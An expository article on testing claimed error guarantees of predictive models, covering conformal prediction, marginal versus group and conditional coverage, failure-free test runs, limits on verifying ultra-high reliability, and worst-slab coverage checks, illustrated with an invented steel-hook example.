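# Testing whether claimed error guarantees hold where they matter most

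## What an error guarantee promises and how it can fail

An error guarantee is a stated limit on the size or frequency of a model's errors, along with the conditions under which it holds. Such guarantees accompany predictive models in medicine, engineering and many other fields because users can't tell from a prediction alone how far to trust it. A guarantee can be an interval around a predicted number, a set of possible diagnoses, a percentage of confidence, or a proof that a machine will stay within safe limits. It can hold on ordinary cases and still fail on the cases people wanted it for. Testing a guarantee from outside mostly means comparing it with the ground truth (the correct answers) on cases that the model's builders did not use.

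Suppose an engineering firm uses a model to predict the load at which a steel hook will break, based on the hook's dimensions, alloy and operating temperature. For one hook, the model predicts 50 kilonewtons, with a 95% interval from 46 to 54. The firm can measure the true breaking load, at some expense, by pulling the hook in a test rig until it breaks. This invented example illustrates most of the ideas that follow.

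The firm could offer a hard bound, which allows no exceptions, or a probabilistic guarantee, which allows a stated rate of failures. With a hard bound, it might promise that the prediction is never wrong by more than 10 kilonewtons for any hook of the permitted sizes and alloys. With a probabilistic guarantee, it might promise that the interval contains the true breaking load in 95% of cases. The share of cases in which the interval actually contains the true value is called its coverage, and the share the firm claims, here 95%, is called the nominal level.

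A single test can refute the hard bound. If the model predicts that a permitted hook will break at 50 kilonewtons and it breaks at 38, the hook is a counterexample, and the bound is false however many later tests satisfy it. The firm may still argue that the rig was faulty or that the hook was not made of a permitted alloy, which is one reason to write the conditions into the guarantee.

The same miss is almost no evidence against the 95% claim. At that level, 100 hooks should produce about five misses, and a run of 100 with none would be surprising, since its probability is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. Only an excess of misses counts against the claim. If coverage really is 95%, ten or more misses in 100 independent tests happen about 3% of the time, so ten misses are grounds for suspicion and twenty would, for practical purposes, show that the claim is false. The weaker claim is therefore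 harder to disprove, because the firm can attribute any single miss to the 5% it allowed for.

### Coverage of which cases?

A rate of failure is always a rate over some population, and most of the trouble with probabilistic guarantees starts there. Write X for the description of a hook, Y for its true breaking load, C(X) for the interval and α for the permitted rate of misses, here 0.05. Three promises then look much alike:

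- Marginal coverage, averaged over all cases: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
- Group coverage, for every group G on a list fixed in advance: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.
- Conditional coverage in its strictest form, for every single input x: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

The term "conditional coverage" often includes group coverage, since both concern part of the population rather than the whole. Most users want its strictest form, but no method can guarantee that without further assumptions, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. Users usually get marginal coverage instead.

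The gap between them can be very large. Suppose the firm breaks 10,000 hooks, and 200 of them are meant for use in extreme cold, where steel turns brittle and a falling load is most likely to kill someone.

| Hooks | Number | Interval contains the true load | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,420 | 380 | 96.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

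The overall coverage is exactly what the firm promised. Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage in each region, weighted by the region's share of the cases, so a region with 2% of the cases has little effect on it. Even if the intervals missed all 200 cold hooks, coverage of 96.9% on the others would be enough for 95% overall. The intervals can miss every case in any region that holds less than 5% of the cases without breaking a 95% marginal guarantee.

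Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give a medical example of the same point in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. If 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black, a 90% guarantee can hold with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients.

Calibration is a related property of models that state probabilities rather than intervals. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability b, the event happens in a share b of them. Calibration is also an average property, so a model that attached "95% sure" to each of the 10,000 intervals in the table, including those for cold hooks, would be perfectly calibrated at that value.

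### Split conformal prediction

Error guarantees for machine-learning models most often come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a model's errors on held-out data to set the size of an interval or a set of possible answers. Its popular variant, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. The textbook treatment is *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

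1. Fit the model f on one batch of broken hooks.
2. Take n further hooks that played no part in the fitting, and record for each the size of the error, |true load − predicted load|. These numbers are the scores.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-square signs mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new hook x, give the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

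With 199 held-out hooks and α = 0.05, the rank is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 4 kilonewtons, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 4 kilonewtons.

To prove this, we rank the new hook's score, still unknown, together with the other 199. If the 200 hooks are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they might have appeared is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks. The probability that it is among the 190 smallest is therefore 190/200, or exactly 95%, and it is among them exactly when it does not exceed q. In general, the probability is at least k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. If no two scores tie, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The extra 1 in the formula counts the new case, and it matters when there are few data. With fewer than 19 held-out hooks, the required rank is larger than the number of scores, so the only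 interval guaranteed to have 95% coverage is infinitely wide.

The argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model makes large errors on the held-out hooks, so q is large and the intervals are wide, but they still have their nominal coverage. The argument assumes only that the hooks are exchangeable, and doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed. Hooks drawn at random from the same production are exchangeable, but hooks tested in one year are probably not exchangeable with hooks made to a new design the next year.

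The coverage figures in the table above can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the recipe gives every hook the same margin q. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.9 kilonewtons for ordinary hooks and 7.6 for cold ones, a margin of 4 gives the table's coverage of 96.1% and 40%. Ordinary hooks get slightly more margin than they need, and cold hooks get far too little. A different score can help. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one that divides each error by an estimate of the noise at that input, so that the intervals are wider where the estimated noise is higher. The marginal guarantee holds with any such score, but the improvement for cold hooks depends on the estimate being right in the cold, where the firm has the fewest broken hooks to learn from.

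### Which cases matter most

"Where they matter most" can mean at least four things, and a test designed for one of them may be useless for another.

The cases that matter most can be those where an error does the most harm. If a miss on a cold hook does a hundred times as much harm as any other miss, the 120 cold misses in the table account for 97% of the total harm, although they are only 24% of the misses. Mehrtens and colleagues found that prediction sets for a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses met their overall coverage level but covered harmless moles too often and every other class, including melanoma, too seldom. With only two classes and a strong imbalance, the common class determines the threshold, and overall coverage can hold while coverage of the minority class "drops near zero", in the words of *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention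 for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

The cases where a guarantee matters most can be the rare ones, regardless of how much harm each error does. Rare inputs lie in sparse regions, parts of the input space with few or no observations to train or test on. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses plant photographs, with thousands of images for common species and a handful for rare ones. Most of the threatened species are rare. Marginal coverage weights each species by its prevalence, so the plants that conservationists most want to find count least. Model builders also usually use most of the few rare examples for training, which leaves few or none for calibration or testing.

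A guarantee can also fail when someone chooses the cases deliberately. If the firm pays a supplier by predicted strength, the supplier has a reason to look for hooks that the model overrates. If the supplier finds them, a kind of hook that made up 2% of the firm's test cases may make up most of its deliveries. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, report that prediction sets for language models, calibrated to 90% coverage, fell to 74% in a changed context and to 47% on the kind of case an attacker would choose.

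An optimiser can do the same damage without any ill will. Suppose the firm's designers generate 1,000 candidate hooks, use the model to predict the breaking load of each, and build the one with the highest prediction. To make the effect plain, suppose also that every hook would really break at 50 kilonewtons and that the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 kilonewtons. Intervals of plus or minus 4 kilonewtons then cover the true load for about 95% of the candidates. But the hook with the highest prediction is the one whose load the model overestimates most, by about 6.5 kilonewtons on average. Its predicted load will be about 56.5 kilonewtons and its interval will almost certainly miss the true load, so the guarantee is close to worthless for the hook the firm builds even though it holds across the 1,000 candidates.

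Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is not confined to noisy models. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in such a way that no assignment could beat a random one. They then optimised the assignment with a predictive model and used predictive models to estimate the benefit, as published work on the problem does. The estimates showed stable gains in employment of around 60% where the true gain was zero. Accuracy on held-out data, good calibration and separate data for choosing and evaluating did not prevent it, because a bias that is small on past cases can be large on the cases an optimiser moves towards. (The real programmes may well work: Bastani and colleagues note that one of the teams concerned has since established gains by a method that needs no predictive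 model.)

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a less clear-cut example from engineering. Optimisers and AI agents searched for aircraft wings using a learned model that estimates a wing's performance in about a second, whereas a full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. The model often predicted strong scores for designs where the simulation was unreliable, and 4,009 of the 6,629 simulation requests returned no score. This is evidence that the model overestimated some wings, but it is weaker than it looks because a failed simulation does not prove that the wing is bad.

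*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) measures this more directly. On two artificial test functions with 20 input variables, the coverage of standard methods looked reasonable on randomly chosen points but varied wildly on the points that the optimiser selected. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift, in which the model helps to decide which inputs it will have to predict next. A random sample of held-out cases does not reproduce this shift, however large the sample is.

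### Four causes of failure

When a guarantee fails, the numbers alone seldom reveal why, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An assumption may have been false from the start. The firm may derive its hard bound by assuming that breaking strength changes only gradually with temperature, when its steel actually turns brittle within a few degrees. In conformal prediction, the false assumption is often harder to see. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a team has two fitted models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration cases, and then computes q from those same cases. The guarantee would be valid for either model alone but not for the chosen one, because that model may have had the smaller error partly by luck on the same data that set its margin, and q will then tend to be too small.

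The proof or the code may contain an error even when every assumption holds. A method or tool is sound if everything it certifies is true, and a small mistake can make it unsound without any visible sign in the output. If a program picks the score one rank too low, for example, coverage with 199 calibration hooks is 94.5%, slightly below the 95% the firm claims. With 19 hooks, coverage is 90%, which means twice the permitted rate of misses.

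A guarantee can fail if the conditions of use change after a correct calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours on tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. The coverage guarantee held on new images from the original clinics but failed on images from the other two until the team recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new setting. A change in the mix of cases can be enough to break the guarantee, even if the model does as well as before on each kind. If the share of cold hooks in the table rises from 2% to 20%, with coverage in each row unchanged, total coverage falls from 95% to about 85%. Selection by an adversary or an optimiser also changes the conditions of use, because it replaces the cases the firm calibrated on with others.

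Finally, a reader may mistake a true guarantee for a different one. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, a description that a marginal guarantee cannot support. An engineer makes the same mistake by reading the interval from 46 to 54 on a cold hook as 95% certain, when the right figure in the example is 40%.

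The conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration data, not just the new cases, which is less widely understood. It describes what would happen if the firm recalibrated with fresh hooks again and again, but most users calibrate once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, drew many calibration sets of ten images each for a tissue classifier with a nominal level of 90%. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the sets produced a classifier with coverage below 85%. With sets of 200 images, that shortfall disappeared. For independent draws, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), which is 1.5 percentage points for the firm's 199 hooks. If the firm calibrated once and got 93.5% coverage, it had mildly bad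 luck, but the guarantee still holds.

Testing on fresh cases from the same source as the calibration data can separate some of these causes. If overall coverage on those cases falls short by more than chance and a small calibration set can explain, the shortfall points to a false assumption or a faulty program. If coverage is right on those cases but wrong in service, the conditions have changed. If it is right in both places but the cold hooks keep breaking below their intervals, the firm has kept its promise of overall coverage, but that was the wrong promise to rely on.

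## How much any amount of testing can establish

Suppose the firm replaces its promise about all hooks with one about cold hooks, and wants evidence for it. The number of hooks it has to break depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out, and for some promises no number is enough.

### Runs without a failure

If a share p of all cases are failures, the probability that n independent random cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

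(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 hooks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that if the rate were 1% or more, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The same conclusion requires 473 hooks if there is one failure and 628 if there are two.

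Testing a rare region by random sampling takes many cases. If a region holds 1% of the inputs, a tester needs about 30,000 random cases to get 300 from that region, and about 33,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. The 10,000 hooks in the earlier example included only 200 cold ones, so even if none of those had failed, the failure rate in the cold could still have been as high as 1.5%. A firm that can choose to test only cold hooks needs just 300 of them. But if it wants 95% confidence in 20 such regions at once, the usual correction allows each region only a twentieth of the 5% risk of error, so each region needs about 600 cases without a failure, or 12,000 in all.

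A 95% interval is allowed to miss 5% of the time, so the tester has to count misses and decide how many are too many. Requiring no misses would be too strict. Fifty-nine hits in a row would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, but a model with exactly 95% coverage would pass that test only one time in twenty. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, it takes about 150 cases from a region to have an 80% chance of detecting that coverage there is 90% instead of 95%, and about 3,100 to detect that it is 94%.

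All of these numbers rest on the same premises, and each premise can fail:

- The cases are independent. If 300 hooks come from ten melts of steel, and hooks from one melt always pass or fail together, the firm has tested ten cases and the upper limit is 26%.
- The tester draws the cases from the population in which people will use the model.
- The model does not change after the test.
- The tester recognises every failure. If the test rig detects only half of them, 300 clean results limit the true rate to 2%.

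### Very small rates

A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours.

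| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is very weak evidence about a failure rate. By the rule of three, a failure-free test that supports the requirement with 95% confidence must run three times as long as the expected wait for one failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that few projects can afford to test more than ten copies.

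Engineers had hoped to get around this with reliability growth models. Programmers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted line, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but by then faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

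Testing reveals frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. The latest repair may also have introduced a new fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the repair.

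Redundancy also can't be relied on to establish extreme reliability from modest tests, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed on one input in a million, a rate high enough to measure, and the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

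That experiment had to use fairly unreliable programs because joint failures in very reliable ones are too rare to see. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. As Butler and Finelli point out, experiments can therefore refute an assumption of independence, but they can't confirm one at these rates.

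### What the replies assume

Testers usually also know who built the system, how, and how well similar systems have worked. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by starting with a prior probability and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with almost no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer had to believe before the test that this chance was already 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

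The prior then has to be justified, and a good record can justify it only to a limited extent. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar software projects are.

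A more conservative Bayesian argument uses only one number, the prior probability θ that the system has no faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. After n clean cases, the probability that the next one fails is then at most about (1 − θ)/(θ × 2.72 × n). The worst case is a failure rate of around 1/n, which is low enough that the system has a good chance of passing the test but high enough to do some harm afterwards. With θ = 0.9, a modest assumption, and 4,600 clean cases, the limit is 9 in a million, compared with about 217 in a million for an observer who began by thinking all failure rates equally likely. But to reach 10⁻⁹ with the same test, the observer would have to be 99.999% sure beforehand that the system was faultless, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that.

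Littlewood makes a more promising argument for systems with a simple backup. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system behind it. The backup may be simple enough to be perfect. Suppose, pessimistically, that if it isn't perfect it fails every time the main system does. Then

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect),

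provided that the two events on the right are independent. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the whole fails on one demand in a million. A test of the main system at this level takes about 46,000 clean demands for 99% confidence, whereas a direct test of the whole would take 4.6 million. The independence in this argument is more plausible than independence between the failures of two complex programs, though a shared misunderstanding of the plant could still undermine it. The 1% is a matter of judgement, perhaps with support from a proof.

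Accelerated testing works when a system gets new inputs rarely and handles them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one with an input per hour needs 32 years, and one with an input per month needs 16 days. They consider the figures for systems with infrequent inputs optimistic, since such systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also check each answer. For predictive models, checking usually limits how much testing is possible. The firm's model can predict a million breaking loads in seconds, but the firm must break a hook to check each one. Simulators can replace the rig, and some methods need fewer runs because they steer the simulator towards rare failures, but the result is then a failure rate in the simulator.

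None of these replies makes testing sufficient for a complex system that has to work almost perfectly on its own. The sensible response is often to design the surroundings so that they don't depend on such a system. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. At Sizewell B, according to Littlewood, experts decided that the evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. Re-examining the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was enough.

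### Coverage at every point

Enough testing can establish that a failure rate is small. But no finite amount of data can establish the strictest form of conditional coverage, 95% for every individual input, unless the firm also assumes something about how breaking loads vary.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that if a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution of the data, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. If the model chooses among diagnoses instead, the set at such an input includes each diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. With 20 possible diagnoses and α = 0.05, the set contains at least 19 of them on average.

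Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove a closely related result. The idea behind both proofs is simple enough to follow with hooks:

1. Choose a temperature and a range around it so narrow that only one hook in a million falls inside. If the firm has 199 hooks, the chance that any of them is in the range is 0.02%.
2. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours except inside that range, where breaking loads are spread evenly between 0 and some enormous number M.
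3. The firm's data almost certainly include no hook from the range, so they look the same in both worlds. The method can't tell which world it is in and has to give the same intervals.
4. To cover 95% of the loads inside the range in the second world, an interval must have a length of at least 0.95 × M. The method therefore has to give an interval this long in our world too, where the loads are perfectly ordinary.
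5. M can be as large as we like, so no finite length is enough.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* reaches the same conclusion by another route, as its title suggests.

 That 2026 paper restates conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger class of distributions, and then applies known limits on statistical tests.

The proof also applies to testers. A tester with a few hundred or even a few million hooks can't tell the two worlds apart, so no finite random test can establish coverage at every point.

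Intervals can still have the right coverage at each point, but nobody can guarantee it without assumptions. Vovk notes that the problem disappears for inputs that recur. If the firm's hooks were used at only ten fixed temperatures and were otherwise identical, the firm could calibrate separately at each temperature. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, coverage at each point can approach the nominal level as data accumulate. An engineer can reasonably assume some smoothness, since steel does not behave as it does in the second world, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being correct.

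### What remains for groups

A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group above a certain size, rather than at every single point. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show that this hardly helps if "every group" is meant literally. If the groups must hold at least 10% of cases, a crude method is to aim for 99.5% marginal coverage. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fall in one group with 10% of the cases, its miss rate is only 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, no distribution-free method can meet this requirement with intervals that are substantially shorter on average than the crude method's.

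For groups as small as the cold hooks, which make up 2% of cases, the crude approach needs 99.9% marginal coverage. With the bell curves from the earlier example, the margin for every hook would rise from 4 kilonewtons to about 15. Cold hooks need that margin, but the other 98% would get it too. The problem is that "every group" includes contrived collections of inputs that nobody would think to name, and a finite sample can't rule out that the misses are concentrated in one of them.

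The firm can get useful guarantees again if it fixes a short list of groups in advance. The simplest method is to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, and the ranking proof then applies within each group. Vovk tried this on a collection of emails with a permitted miss rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the average miss rate over eight random splits was 3.6% for ordinary email and 9.1% for spam. With separate thresholds, it was 5.1% and 5.2%. He advises against letting a typical category fall much below 100 cases.

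The list can be longer and the groups can overlap, within limits. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups on it can divide in every possible way. For the list of all "balls", each containing the inputs within some distance of a given input, the VC dimension is one more than the number of measured features. Their method gives useful intervals when the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data in the smallest permitted group. If it reaches roughly twice the total number of data points, the crude approach is again about as good as any. A firm with a few features and thousands of hooks is below this threshold, but a hospital with a few hundred images of thousands of pixels each may not be.

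Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), shows how the guarantee weakens as a group gets rarer. The method fits thresholds for d listed groups on n held-out cases. With high probability, the miss rate in every group G exceeds α by no more than a constant times

√(α × (d log n + t)/(n × P(G))) + (d log n + t)/(n × P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of cases and t sets the level of confidence. The product n × P(G) is the number of held-out cases the firm can expect from the group. If one group is a hundred times rarer than another, the first term is ten times larger for it and the second a hundred times larger. Unlike the usual conformal guarantee, this one describes the calibration set the firm actually has. Duchi also shows that the dependence on sample size and number of groups is close to the best possible in the worst case.

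*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same trade-off for groups based on how reliable the model seems. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to the individual case but contain fewer cases, which leads to larger prediction sets. The firm faces this trade-off with the cold hooks, because it has to define their group narrowly for the guarantee to mean much and broadly to have enough data.

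### Refuting and supporting a guarantee

A counterexample refutes the firm's hard bound whether a competitor picked the hook at random, followed a hunch or searched through a million designs. To test a probabilistic guarantee, the competitor needs repeated tests, but it can still run them all on one design at one temperature. For example, it can make 100 hooks to the same drawing and break them all at −30 °C. If the intervals missed 20 of the 100 results, that would be strong evidence that coverage there is below 95%, however well the intervals do elsewhere.

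The value of passing results depends on how the tester chose the cases. If the competitor picks 300 hooks on a hunch and none fails, the rule of three does not apply, because the hooks are not a random sample. The tester may favour some kinds of hook, as long as every kind has a known chance of selection and the calculation corrects for it. If each choice depends on earlier results, the tester needs different statistics. If 300 hooks drawn at random from this year's production all pass, they support a failure rate below 1% for that production as a whole. But for a customer who buys only the hooks meant for extreme cold, only about six of those tests are relevant, and six passes are compatible with a failure rate of 39%.

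## Checking coverage on held-out data, group by group and region by region

The easiest test of a coverage guarantee uses labelled cases that come from the same source as the calibration data but were not used to fit or calibrate the model. The share of these cases whose interval contains the true value estimates marginal coverage. It is harder to find out whether the misses are concentrated in particular groups or regions, and the available tests differ mainly in how the tester decides where to look.

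### Named groups

If the firm has a list of groups, the tester can compute the coverage of each group G directly:

C(G) = (hits in G) / (cases in G).

For the 200 cold hooks, coverage is 80/200, or 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the intervals clearly fail in the cold. If there had been only 20 cold hooks, with 18 hits, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would run from 68% to 99%. That range includes both the promised level and coverage low enough to be a serious failure.

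Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, report coverage by skin type for photographs of 114 skin conditions. Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall had 86% coverage for the skin type with the lowest coverage. Calibrating separately for each skin type left this minimum at 86%, and their own method raised it to 87%, a gain no larger than the standard error.

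The tester has to define groups by what is known before the outcome. Suppose the firm's interval for a batch of identical hooks is 46 to 54 kilonewtons, and exactly 95% of them break in that range. If the tester groups together the hooks that broke below 46, coverage in that group is zero, although nothing is wrong with the interval. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, a measure that groups cases by outcome signalled a failure in intervals that had the right coverage at every input.

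Coverage by diagnosis, such as coverage of melanomas, also groups cases by outcome. It is worth measuring because it shows which patients' diagnoses are missed most often, but low coverage for a diagnosis does not by itself refute a claim about coverage for each input. For images, the claim about each input may be less useful than coverage by diagnosis. If a photograph fully determines the diagnosis, its prediction set either contains that diagnosis or doesn't, so coverage for that photograph is 0% or 100% and cannot be 90%.

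### Clusters and slabs

A tester without a list of groups can let a program make one. The usual choice is k-means, which sorts cases into a fixed number K of clusters with similar inputs. The coverage gap is then the average distance between the clusters' coverage and the nominal level:

coverage gap = (1/K) × Σ |C(G) − (1 − α)|.

This formula weights all clusters equally, though some testers weight each cluster by its share of the cases. Either way, chance alone produces a gap. If true coverage is 90% everywhere and each cluster has 50 cases, a cluster's measured coverage will typically be about 3 percentage points too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel out because the formula uses absolute values.

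Clusters can also hide a real failure. The program groups hooks by their similarity across all features. If coverage depends only on temperature and the firm records eight features, most clusters will therefore contain both warm and cold hooks.

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed searching for the worst region instead. Their regions are slabs, which are slices of the input space between two parallel planes. A direction v gives each feature a weight, so that v·x is a weighted sum of the features of case x, and a slab contains the cases for which this sum lies between two limits:

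S(v, a, b) = {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}.

If all the weight is on temperature, a slab is a range of temperatures. For each direction, the program finds the limits a and b that give the lowest coverage among slabs that hold at least a share δ of the cases. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any direction tried. Cauchois and colleagues drew 1,000 directions at random.

They measured worst-slab coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 10,000 test images, 1,536 features and slabs that held at least 20% of the images. Two methods that adapt the prediction sets to the input had higher worst-slab coverage than standard conformal prediction, one by about 3 to 5 percentage points and the other by about 5 to 7. In one of their simulations, where they could calculate the true coverage at each input, worst-slab coverage ranked the methods correctly.

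The minimum share δ limits what the search can find. With δ = 10%, a slab that contains all the cold hooks, 2% of production, must also contain at least four times as many others. Based on the coverage of each kind in the earlier table, the slab would have about 85% coverage. The true figure for cold hooks is 40%, so the search would reveal a problem but greatly understate its size. A lower δ would bring the measured coverage closer to 40%, but it would also be noisier because each slab would contain fewer cases.

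### Searching overstates failures

Suppose a tester divides 2,000 hooks into 20 groups of 100, and true coverage is exactly 95% in each. The lowest measured coverage among the groups will average about 90.6% because of the winner's curse. The 86% for the worst skin type may be slightly too low for the same reason. A search over slabs compares far more than 20 regions, so the effect is larger.

Braun and colleagues isolated it by assigning hits and misses at random, independently of the inputs, so that true coverage was 80% everywhere. They then searched 1,000 slabs, each with at least 10% of the cases. The average reported minimum was below 80%, and it fell further as they added features. Cauchois and colleagues had already given a limit on the error. With high probability, the measured coverage of every slab is within a constant times

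√((min{d, log |V|} × log n + t) / (δn))

of its true coverage, where d is the number of features, |V| the number of directions, n the number of cases and t sets the confidence level. The formula shows that the error shrinks with the number of cases in the smallest permitted slab, δn, and can grow with the number of features. But it leaves the constant unspecified, so a tester can't use it to decide whether a particular result is bad luck.

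Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, remove the bias by splitting the test data. For example, they use 25% of the cases to find the worst slab and the other 75% to measure its coverage. Because the second set had no influence on the choice of slab, it gives an unbiased estimate of that slab's coverage.

Splitting the test data reduces the power to detect bad slabs. With 1,500 test cases, the search would have only 375, and a slab with 10% of them would contain about 38. At 90% coverage, the standard error for such a slab is almost 5 percentage points, so the search will often pick a slab whose coverage is low by chance over one whose coverage is truly low. The remaining cases will then show nothing wrong with the slab it picked. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, found that the split version's coverage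 estimates were often very close to the nominal level. They feared that it masked local failures, and they relied mainly on the biased version.

That choice makes individual values hard to interpret. On their nine real datasets, the biased measure was below the nominal 90% for every method, and most values were between 65% and 80%. Some of that shortfall would appear even if the intervals were perfect. Large differences between methods on the same data are more informative. On a dataset of health spending, standard conformal intervals had worst-slab coverage of 44%, compared with 80% for intervals that adapt to the estimated noise. The search alone seems unlikely to produce a difference that large.

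A permutation test can avoid both problems. The tester shuffles the hits and misses among the cases, so that they no longer depend on the inputs, and runs the same search again. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how low the minimum coverage tends to fall by chance. If the real minimum is lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is evidence that coverage varies with the inputs. The tester can use all the data for this test, but still needs fresh cases to estimate the true coverage of the worst slab.

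The split version can find failures when there are enough datasets to average out the noise. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 81 regression datasets, with up to 5,000 test cases each and five random splits. The study tested seven pretrained neural networks for tabular data and several conventional models. At a nominal level of 90%, typical worst-slab coverage was below marginal coverage for every model, though only slightly for the best three networks. This shortfall was measured on cases not used to search for the worst slab, so the search did not create it. Results for individual datasets varied considerably between splits.

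Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the intervals with nine conformal methods, five of which adjust the interval to the input. None consistently brought worst-slab coverage closer to the nominal level. One conventional model's intervals were too wide on average. Standard conformal calibration narrowed them until marginal coverage was about right, but this lowered coverage in the worst slab, where the extra width had helped.

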